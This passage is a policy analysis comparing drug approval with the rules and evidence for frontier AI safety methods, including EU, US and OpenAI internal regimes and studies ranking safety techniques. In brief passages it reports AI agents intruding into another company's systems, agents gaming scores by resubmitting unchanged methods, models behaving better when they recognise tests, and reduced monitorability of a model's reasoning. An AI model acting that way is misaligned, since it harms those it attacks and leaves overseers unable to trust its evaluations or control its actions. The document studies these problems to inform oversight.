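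ALLHAT gives clearer support for comparing drugs than for doing so before approval. The trial took eight years, and if approval had depended on it, patients whose blood pressure did not respond to diuretics would have had to wait for the newer drugs. It also needed a public sponsor, because manufacturers had little reason to pay for a trial in which an old, off-patent drug might do better.

Waiting for a later trial helps only if somebody runs it and doctors act on the result. Sorenson and colleagues warn that prescribing habits are hard to change. Companies are also slow to finish studies that regulators order. Naci and colleagues report that only about half of the drugs given accelerated approval by the FDA between 2009 and 2013 had met their study requirements after at least three years on the market. Five years after approval of high-risk medical devices, companies had completed fewer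 than 15% of the follow-up studies they had started. Approving a drug and ordering a study to run alongside it, which looked attractive in the earlier example of methods A and B, therefore requires a regulator willing to withdraw approval if the company never delivers the study.

### Leaving the comparison to those who pay

In Europe, the regulator generally decides whether a company may sell a drug, and an assessment body then compares it with existing treatments to help decide what the health system should pay. A drug that is no better than its rivals can stay on the market, but the company may have to charge less for it.

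Under German rules in place since 2011, a company can set its own price for a drug for the first six months after launch, as Glaus, Herrle and colleagues explain. It must then negotiate a price based on how much the drug adds to the comparator named by the Federal Joint Committee. If the company has no comparative data, the price is lower. Patients get the drug at once, and the company has a financial reason to make the comparison.

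Assessment bodies have found no proven added benefit for most new products, according to Naci and colleagues. This finding partly reflects missing trials, so it does not show that most new drugs are no better than the old ones. If a company never tested its drug against the right comparator, the assessors cannot credit the drug with an advantage that it might have.

The financial incentive also seems weaker than its supporters might hope. The use of appropriate comparators fell from 78% to 39% while the German system was in force. It might have fallen further without that system, and Germany is only one market, so a company may design its trials mainly for the FDA and accept a lower German price. Still, the figures give little reason to think that pressure from payers after approval will reliably produce comparisons before it.

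One solution would be for the European Medicines Agency to make the comparison itself while it is reviewing the evidence. Towse reports that when the agency informally asked for views, the assessment bodies opposed the idea because they regarded the work as theirs. Some companies feared that the assessors would ignore the agency's findings, so the comparison would only add another requirement for them to meet. Towse's institute receives money from the drug industry, but his account does not flatter the companies, since it reports that some of them opposed any comparison by the agency.

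The EU instead has its national assessment bodies work together. Since 12 January 2025, they have carried out joint clinical assessments of new cancer drugs and of advanced therapies such as gene treatments. Orphan drugs follow in 2028 and all other new medicines in 2030. The assessors examine the comparative evidence once for the whole EU, alongside the regulator's review. They do not decide whether the drug is worth its price or give it an overall rating, and each country can still draw its own conclusions.

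This should save companies from submitting the same trials separately to many countries. It may also make the comparison requirement harder to meet, because countries use different standard treatments and can ask for results against each of them. By the time the assessors ask, the company has usually finished its main trial and can offer only indirect comparisons. The same EU law therefore lets companies seek joint advice on a trial's design while they can still change the comparator.

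## What AI rules and proposals now require

As of December 2026, a company can normally release a new frontier AI model in the European Union or the United States without getting permission first, unlike a new medicine. No public body in either place approves the model's safety methods, and none of the main laws on frontier AI requires the developer to compare them with other methods. Some of these laws do require developers to give reasons or make other kinds of comparisons.

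### Reasons for a design in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed rules on design choices cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or score borrowers. Once those rules apply, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider's technical file to include the key design choices, their rationale, and any trade-offs the provider made in choosing technical solutions to comply with the Act.

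A provider that accepted lower accuracy to make its system easier for staff to supervise would have to record that trade-off, but it would not have to list every option it rejected or judge them all by the same criteria. This requirement is a weak form of the duty to give reasons. Most providers will check their own compliance and sign a declaration, so officials may never read the reasons.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must also document key design choices and the reasons for them. Developers of the most advanced models have further duties, including evaluating their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. "Systemic risk" means large-scale harm that stems from the abilities of the most capable models.

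A developer can meet these further duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Regulators presume that a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter and Meta has not.

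### A pass mark that the developer sets

In aviation and nuclear power, a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable, but under the Code the developer proposes the limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The developer identifies the risks, defines tiers for each one based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It then evaluates the model, estimates the risk and adds a safety margin to allow for problems such as people finding ways around the safeguards. It may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

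The developer must justify that judgement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. The Office can let a developer acting in good faith send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, but the developer does not have to wait for its approval.

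For each safeguard it uses, the developer must explain in the report how the safeguard meets the Code's requirements and what its limitations are. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse some requests and restricting who can use it. The developer doesn't have to discuss safeguards it didn't use, so it could test two methods, choose the less safe one because it was cheaper, and write a complete report without mentioning the other. By contrast, a road builder in the EU has to disclose the environmental effects of every main alternative it studied.

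The report must compare the risk when the safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. This roughly compares the chosen method with no method, so it can show that the method helps, but not whether another would help more.

The Code requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate models and estimate risk, but only "appropriate" safeguards to reduce it. An introductory clause adds that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art, unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. This resembles Sweden's requirement to use the best available technique. To meet the Code's standard, developers have to know something about their rivals' methods, but they don't have to write the comparison down.

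The closest thing to a written comparison of methods is a "gap analysis", which Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen suggest for companies that have not signed the Code. Such a company could compare its own measures with those in the Code. Signatories have a similar duty on security, but only if they depart from the Code's listed ways of protecting a model from theft. They must then explain how their substitute achieves the same objective. British nuclear regulators treat departures from good practice in much the same way.

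### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also sets fewer requirements for a developer that can show its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that already meets the Code's criteria. The developer does not have to engage outside evaluators before release, as Kodama and Chen explain, or give them free access afterwards. It can also skip the six-monthly update to its report if the new model is similarly safe on every systemic risk the developer has identified.

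*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, describes the test as a comparison of benchmark scores and of features such as the models' architecture. It adds that a developer typically has this information only about its own models. A developer could most obviously use the test for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already evaluated.

This test is similar to a non-inferiority trial in which the company picks the comparator from its own products. The developer must justify the claim in its report, so the AI Office can check its reasoning. But the test determines only how much scrutiny the new model needs. If both models rely on the same weak safeguard, the new one can pass as similarly safe, and nobody has to check whether a better safeguard exists. Neither this test nor the Act's documentation duties amount to an alternatives analysis.

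### Disclosure in the American states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lets developers choose their own safety methods. It applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

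A company must follow the framework it writes. Kodama and Chen note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach. A developer that promised to compare safety methods before every release would therefore be legally required to do so. But it has little reason to make that promise, because without it the developer cannot be fined for skipping the comparison. The maximum fine is also small, at most 0.2% of revenue per violation for a company large enough to be covered.

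New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law. It requires more detailed frameworks, and developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Like California's law, it leaves the release decision with the developer.

States have disagreed more about outside evaluation. In July 2025, California's legislators added a requirement that developers hire a third-party evaluator, but they removed it before the bill passed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws and proposals. California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used one. Illinois's later law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation. An outside evaluator could find that another method works better, but only if someone asks it to assess methods other than the developer's.

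CSIS found four duties shared by all nine texts: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The shared duties do not include comparing ways to reduce those risks.

### What Washington has ordered and proposed

In spring 2026, the White House briefly considered something closer to pre-release approval, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that models with serious security implications might be released only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS.

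The executive order that followed on 2 June relied on voluntary cooperation from developers. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the order told agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or permits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from five large developers before release. The government does not make any decision about a developer's safety methods under the order or these agreements.

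The government can still stop a model by other means. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. This kind of power can be stronger than a licensing regime, but it doesn't involve an application in which a developer would set out its methods and the alternatives.

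Three proposals would create more formal federal duties. Two Republican congressmen announced the FRONTIER Act in July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Democrat and a Republican introduced the American AI Security Act in November (MeriTalk). The third is a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress, according to a Politico report relayed by CNA.

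| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Do alternatives appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The developer, subject to independent audits | Model cards (summaries of a model's abilities and tests), risk frameworks, audits and incident reports | Not in the sponsors' summary, as reported |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) recommends changes, and release generally depends on making them | Access to the model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans | Not as a duty on the developer |
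| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks for a halt | Findings of registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | No; the test is how much harm the model threatens |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to approval regulation. The NSA would review whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. If the agency thought a filter on the model's answers was too weak, it could presumably recommend restricting access to vetted users instead. It would then choose between safety methods, but only after finding fault with the one proposed. English planning law treats alternatives similarly.

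The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on a similar feature in another proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate every model before release but would not let it block any. The institute wrote that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

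Suppose that 15 developers each submit four models a year, and that a review takes one team the full 60 days. A team can review about six models a year, so the agency needs ten teams to review all 60 models. With five teams, half the models would be released without a completed review. If the agency has ten teams but comparing safety methods doubles the work, the teams would have to work in pairs to meet the deadline, and could again review only half the models. With a deadline like this, a comparison that takes up the reviewers' time can leave more models unchecked, unless the developer does most of the work before the 60 days begin.

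Anthropic's draft would reportedly let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The threshold is fixed and very high, so a judge could not halt a model whose risk fell below it, even if the developer had ignored a cheap method that would have made the model much safer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

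Congress had passed none of these proposals when its members went home to campaign in October. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### OpenAI's internal approvals

Some developers have begun to require approval from their own managers. OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. The company wants these documents to become full safety cases, though it doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

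In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes what the documents should cover. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, keep the model contained and monitor what it does. A colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and sets out both in a dissent report. The team must respond to this report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

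Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions a requirement to list the safety methods that the team considered and rejected. An alternative is most likely to come up in the dissent report. The dissenter's job is to find weaknesses in the proposed plan, not to develop a rival, but the report could still object that a different way of containing the model would be safer. In Sweden, critics of this kind had more effect on the nuclear waste company than its written comparisons did, but they were independent of the company, unlike OpenAI's dissenter, who works for OpenAI.

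The guidelines could also produce some of the evidence that a comparison needs. After a serious incident, researchers would rerun parts of the training with one element removed to find out what caused the behaviour, and OpenAI would publish the conclusions. Other developers might then learn which training methods to avoid, but only after a serious incident had occurred.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover training but not the release of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation may oversee them. OpenAI is therefore both applicant and regulator, and it can change the rules when it likes.

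### Comparing AI with other ways of doing a job

US government agencies have had to make a broader comparison when they use AI themselves. In March 2024 the White House budget office told them to write an impact assessment before using AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Each agency had to state what it expected to gain, preferably in measurable terms such as shorter waiting times. If it could not measure the benefit, it had to show that AI was better suited to the task than other strategies.

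Under a budget office memorandum that the office replaced in April 2025, an agency that wanted software to sort benefit claims might have had to consider hiring more staff or simplifying the form instead. The agency judged its own proposal, and it compared ways to do the job rather than ways to make the software safe. Agencies must still assess "high-impact" uses of AI, including their purpose and expected benefit. None of the frontier AI rules requires a developer to consider whether to use AI at all.

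### The search for a fairer lending model

American fair-lending law has gone further, because a better alternative could make a lender's model unlawful. Under the "effects test" in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. If its model refused one racial group much more often than another, for example, the lender had to show that the model met a legitimate business need. Even then, the model could be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would have met that need just as well.

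This may sound like a demand to give up accuracy for fairness, but two models can be equally accurate and treat groups very differently. Suppose that a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that in each group 60 would repay a loan and 40 would not. Both of the models below make 20 mistakes in 200 decisions:

| | Good borrowers refused | Bad borrowers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
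| Model 1, group A | 2 | 8 | 66 |
| Model 1, group B | 8 | 2 | 54 |
| Model 2, group A | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Model 2, group B | 5 | 5 | 60 |

Each model approves 120 loans, of which 10 go bad, so the lender earns the same from either if the loans are the same size. But Model 1 approves 12 more people from group A than from group B, while Model 2 approves equal numbers from each. Two models can be equally profitable but make mistakes about different people because several kinds of information predict repayment about equally well. For example, one model might use the length of a person's credit history and another the cash flow in their bank account.

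A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer Model 2, and may never find it. The search is fairly easy, since a lender can train hundreds of scoring models on the same records and measure the accuracy and disparity of each. Regulators can also search. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises large lenders, reported that its examiners had used open-source software to find possible alternatives to some credit card lenders' models, so those lenders could not keep an alternative out of the comparison just by not looking for it.

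If a lender tries hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest disparity, that disparity will be small partly by chance, so the lender should test the model on new data. The lender also doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, so, unlike the table, it cannot count all of a model's mistakes.

The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination of this kind. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed removing the effects test from its regulation. Lenders can no longer expect federal examiners to press them to search for fairer models. Mortgage lenders have more reason to keep searching, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring such claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. Some states also enforce similar rules.

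## Whether AI safety methods can be compared reliably

An AI developer can copy a model, apply a different safety method to each copy, and put all the copies through the same tests. This ought to make comparison easier than in medicine or nuclear waste, where nobody can copy a patient or a piece of bedrock. The developer can find out fairly easily which copy does best on the tests, but it is much harder to know whether that copy will also do best in use.

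### What a fair comparison holds equal

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety methods by whether they act on the data, the model, the system around it or the wider "ecosystem". A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training text. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests or to stay honest under pressure. It can also filter the model's answers, monitor its actions or restrict who uses it.

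The choice of training affects a model's safety. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models that shared a base model but had different later training, and found that their safety profiles differed markedly.

A fair test starts every method from the same base model and gives each the same computing time and tuning effort. A developer that tries fifty settings of its own method and only one of a rival's is like a drug company that tests its product against too low a dose of the old drug.

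Testers should also adjust the methods to refuse the same share of harmless requests before comparing them, because a model that refuses every request blocks all the harmful ones but is useless. Suppose method A lets through 2% of harmful requests and refuses 6% of harmless ones, while method B lets through 4% and refuses 1%. A lets through half as many harmful requests, but this may only be because it is stricter. If B would let through just 1% of harmful requests when adjusted to refuse 6% of harmless ones, B is the better method.

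### Automated researchers and human ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) evaluated about 1,600 training methods on standard tests. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, which targeted ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on the same small open model. Every method used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

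Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap between the untreated model and perfect behaviour that it closed. They combined results from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, rather than the 50% given by an ordinary average.

They also asked 28 safety researchers, who had 2.5 years' experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. The researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

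Chen and colleagues nevertheless do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents saw their scores and revised their methods, but each human idea got only one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, so part of the lead was luck. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average, compared with about 3 points for four such methods.

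The choice of human baseline also affects the comparison. On deception, a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and six human researchers closing an average of 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

Usefulness was not quite equal either. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But each test had just 200 to 300 questions, so they could usually detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of the gain in safety may therefore have come from making the model less useful.

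The same study includes something closer to a direct comparison of two methods. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training, because Sonnet 5 used the same audit to pick its solution from more than 50 candidates, and the full training has to deal with more than those ten failures.

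The search for alternatives was cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in AI fees, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the chips they trained on. A human researcher, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, cost $1,200 for eight hours.

Anyone running such a search also has to watch for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Of those, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A company could do the same when preparing an application, so a regulator would need to know about every attempt, not just the best one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the mistakes AI agents make in safety research tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among five copies of Claude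 is weak evidence, much like the agreement among Sweden's six nuclear waste experts in 1992.

### Filtering the data or treating the model afterwards

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that act at different stages of a model's development. The researchers built several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained one model on ordinary text and others on text from which a filter had removed documents related to biological threats. They then gave the model trained on ordinary text "circuit breaking", which is further training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics.

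Neither method did much harm to the models' general abilities, but each did better on different tests:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about risky biology | Good | Slightly better |
| The same subject, without showing the model the options | Better, at the level of guessing | Good |
| After further training on unrelated text | Protection holds | Protection soon fails |
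| After deliberate retraining on risky biology | Lasts more than ten times as long | Fails much sooner |
| When the prompt contains the risky information | Little protection | Good |

The better method therefore depends on how people will use the model. If the developer publishes the model so that anyone can retrain it, the third and fourth rows matter most and filtering looks better. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers but lets it search the web, the last row matters more. Combining both methods did best overall, though no defence withstood every attack. All these tests measured knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability, not whether the model could help someone cause harm.

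The filter itself used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but testing it meant training another model from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

California's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 4,400 times as many. A frontier developer is unlikely to train a second model of that size to compare two filters. It would have to compare them on small models and hope the ranking holds for the large one. Methods applied after the main training take much less computation to compare at full size.

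### How many trials a rare failure needs

The failures that matter most may be very rare. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses with one method and once in 20,000 with another. The formula for drug trials, with the same 90% chance of detecting a real difference and 5% chance of a false finding, gives the number of trials for each method:

10.5 × (0.0001 + 0.00005) ÷ 0.00005² ≈ 630,000

The tester would expect about 63 failures with the first method and 31 or 32 with the second. At $30,000 a patient, a drug trial of that size would cost about $19 billion per group. If each AI trial is a short exchange that costs one cent, the test would cost $6,300 per method. If each is a long task that costs $5, the test would cost about $3 million per method, which a large developer could still afford.

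Testers usually use another AI model to decide which of the 630,000 answers are failures. If this grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, it would produce about 630 false alarms alongside the 63 real failures, and the tester would need about 9 million trials per method to detect the difference between methods. Having people check the roughly 700 flagged answers would be much cheaper, but they would still miss any failures that the grader had passed as safe.

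The trials also have to differ from one another. Suppose a model fails in one situation out of 10,000, but fails every time in that situation. A tester who wrote 1,000 situations and ran each one 630 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

Even a huge and varied test can produce the wrong ranking if it doesn't resemble real use. In this example, 95% of a model's work is conversation and 5% is long tasks that it carries out by itself:

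| | Failures in conversation | Failures in long tasks | Failures in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| Method B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 6,900 |

If the test consists only of conversations, A looks twice as safe as B, even though it is twice as dangerous in actual use. A developer can reduce this error by drawing its tests from records of how people use its existing models, but people may use a new model in new ways.

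Because of such problems, a regulator would probably want evidence besides test scores. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for AI that rest mainly on tests of the finished model. They point out that in aerospace, engineering decisions made throughout development make a system safe to use, and testing is only one part of the argument. An explanation of why a method should work can help a regulator judge whether a test result will hold elsewhere. For example, a model that never learned a dangerous fact cannot recall it, however the question is worded.

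### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave better during a test because it detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run.

A change of that size could distort a comparison. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each leaves a model that misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If the first model recognises 2% of tests, it will misbehave in 9.8% of all tests. If the second recognises 20.6%, it will misbehave in 7.9%. The second method appears to reduce misbehaviour by about a fifth compared with the first, although the two models would behave identically in use. A larger sample doesn't help, because with about 4,900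 trials per method, evaluators would usually mistake this false difference for a real one.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, or measure evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) and take it into account. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased this awareness. One way to detect it is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but this works only if that reasoning reveals what is influencing the model.

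OpenAI found in September 2026 that monitoring models through their reasoning was becoming less dependable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could oversee GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, in this way. Monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at most output lengths.

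OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. This result is less reassuring if Astra has only become better at recognising tests, which is harder to determine when its reasoning reveals less.

Reading a model's reasoning is also a safety method. A developer that had compared it with other kinds of monitoring on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to repeat the comparison for Astra.

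### Whether a ranking holds for another model

Even when the tests stay the same, methods can change places as models get larger. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training methods on one family of models, using the same software and settings. These are the shares of school-level maths problems that models of two sizes solved after training with each of five methods:

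| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy good answers, while the other methods use information about which answers are better or worse. Anyone who chose a method from the results for the smaller model would have picked SFT, which came last on the larger one.

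This study had one author, used one family of models, and tested mathematics rather than safety. Part of the reversal came from how neatly the models laid out their answers. The rankings also depended on the test. At the smaller model size, the gap between the best and worst of the five methods was more than 15 points on these problems but well under one point on competition mathematics.

Li also tested 19 variations on DPO at the smaller size, and none was significantly better than the original. A company could list all 19 in its application as alternatives to DPO without having considered anything that would make much difference.

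The evidence suggests that rankings of safety methods are more stable. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested a method that adds reflections on safety to the text a model first learns from. The method beat later safety training alone at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, although its lead in recognising unsafe content shrank as the models grew. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a new training method's lead over standard DPO grew across three model sizes. In both cases, the researchers were testing their own method.

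There is also some evidence that filtering is more effective in larger models. *DETER* (2026) cites earlier work that found this when filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how model size affects the durability of filtering in models trained on biological data.

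Chen and colleagues retested their chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the methods still worked. However, the retests compared each method with no treatment, not with the runner-up, so they do not show whether it is still the best one on a larger model.

Evaluators would learn more by testing at least two methods on models of several sizes and looking at the trend. Suppose method A leads method B by 10 points at 1 billion parameters and by 6 points at 4 billion. If the lead keeps falling by 4 points each time the model becomes four times as large, B will be ahead at 64 billion. Extending the trend is still a guess, and it does not account for changes in how developers build models.

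### When methods interfere with each other

Developers use several safety methods together, and the best single method may not belong in the best combination. Suppose monitor A misses 10% of a model's harmful actions, B 12% and C 20%. If B also misses 70% of the actions that A misses, using A and B together still leaves 7% undetected. If C's mistakes are unrelated to A's, using A and C together leaves only 2% undetected, even though C is the worst monitor by itself.

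Training methods can also weaken one another. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, by applying them in pairs, one after the other, to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the protection from the first.

One small model had a harmful response rate of 46.7% on a set of difficult requests after safety training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Adding a privacy defence raised the rate to 51.0%. After a different safety method, the same defence lowered the rate from 29.5% to 25.9%. The results also depended on the order of the methods. On the same model, a second privacy defence undid about 31% of DPO's safety gain when applied after DPO, but DPO did not weaken that defence when applied after it.

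The figure of 57 probably overstates how often serious conflicts occur. Meng and colleagues counted any loss of protection, however small, and trained each combination only once, so some losses may be due to chance. They warn against treating the count as a general rate of conflict. In several cases, though, the second defence undid more than half of the first one's benefit.

Testing every combination of methods quickly becomes impractical. Ten methods can form 1,023 different sets, ignoring order, which would require about 640 million trials at 630,000 per set. A developer could instead start with the set it plans to use and replace one method at a time. With one alternative for each of the ten methods, this requires 11 tests, including one of the original set. These tests would show whether any single replacement improves the set, but they would miss a better set that differs in two or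 more methods.

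## Whether approval of an AI safety method should require a comparison

A developer can compare AI safety methods with few resources, but the ranking may not hold for a larger model or outside the test. An uncertain ranking is good enough for deciding what to try next, but perhaps not for deciding whether to delay a release. The main proposals for AI approval address the more basic question of how a regulator could judge even one model.

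### What developers would have to show

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation by the regulator's powers to make a firm test its product and to veto the next step if the results are poor. Together these powers lead firms to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm does.

This works for medicines because the regulator knows what the product is and who makes it, can measure the main dangers, and can check whether the firm ran its tests. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, though they think it could. Their conditions are about judging one product, and none requires a rival to compare it with.

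*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme based on aircraft certification. A developer would need a regulator's permission before training a large model, and the regulator would first check the developer's safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that this general kind of approval regulation would be lawful in the United States.

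Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, would instead leave the developer to choose safety methods that suit its system and then argue that the result is safe enough. They reason that developers know more than regulators, and that rules naming particular methods could lock in poor ones.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that the regulator set limits on risk, for illustration a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI systems escape human control. It also comes close to proposing a duty to use the better method. If researchers found a way to build powerful AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, governments might need to require it for every model above a certain capability level, even if it cost more. The government would then make the comparison once for everybody, as the EU does when it restricts a chemical.

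All these proposals involve judging whether a model is safe enough. The argument for also requiring developers to explain why they chose one safety method over another rests mostly on analogy with the regulation of nuclear waste, medicines and chemicals.

### ALARP for AI

ALARP, with its test of gross disproportion, involves alternatives more directly. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) recommended it for choosing among safeguards on models that write computer code. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) suggested it while the EU was still drafting the Act, as an alternative to reducing risk "as far as possible". Taken literally, that phrase would require a developer to use the safest method regardless of cost.

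Feakins and colleagues also favour ALARP. They would have developers record every action taken to reduce a risk, until someone responsible for the risk accepts what remains. In one of their examples, a model might help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon because its training data contain dangerous information. The developer cannot remove all of this information, so it trains the model to refuse such requests. Some harmful answers still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

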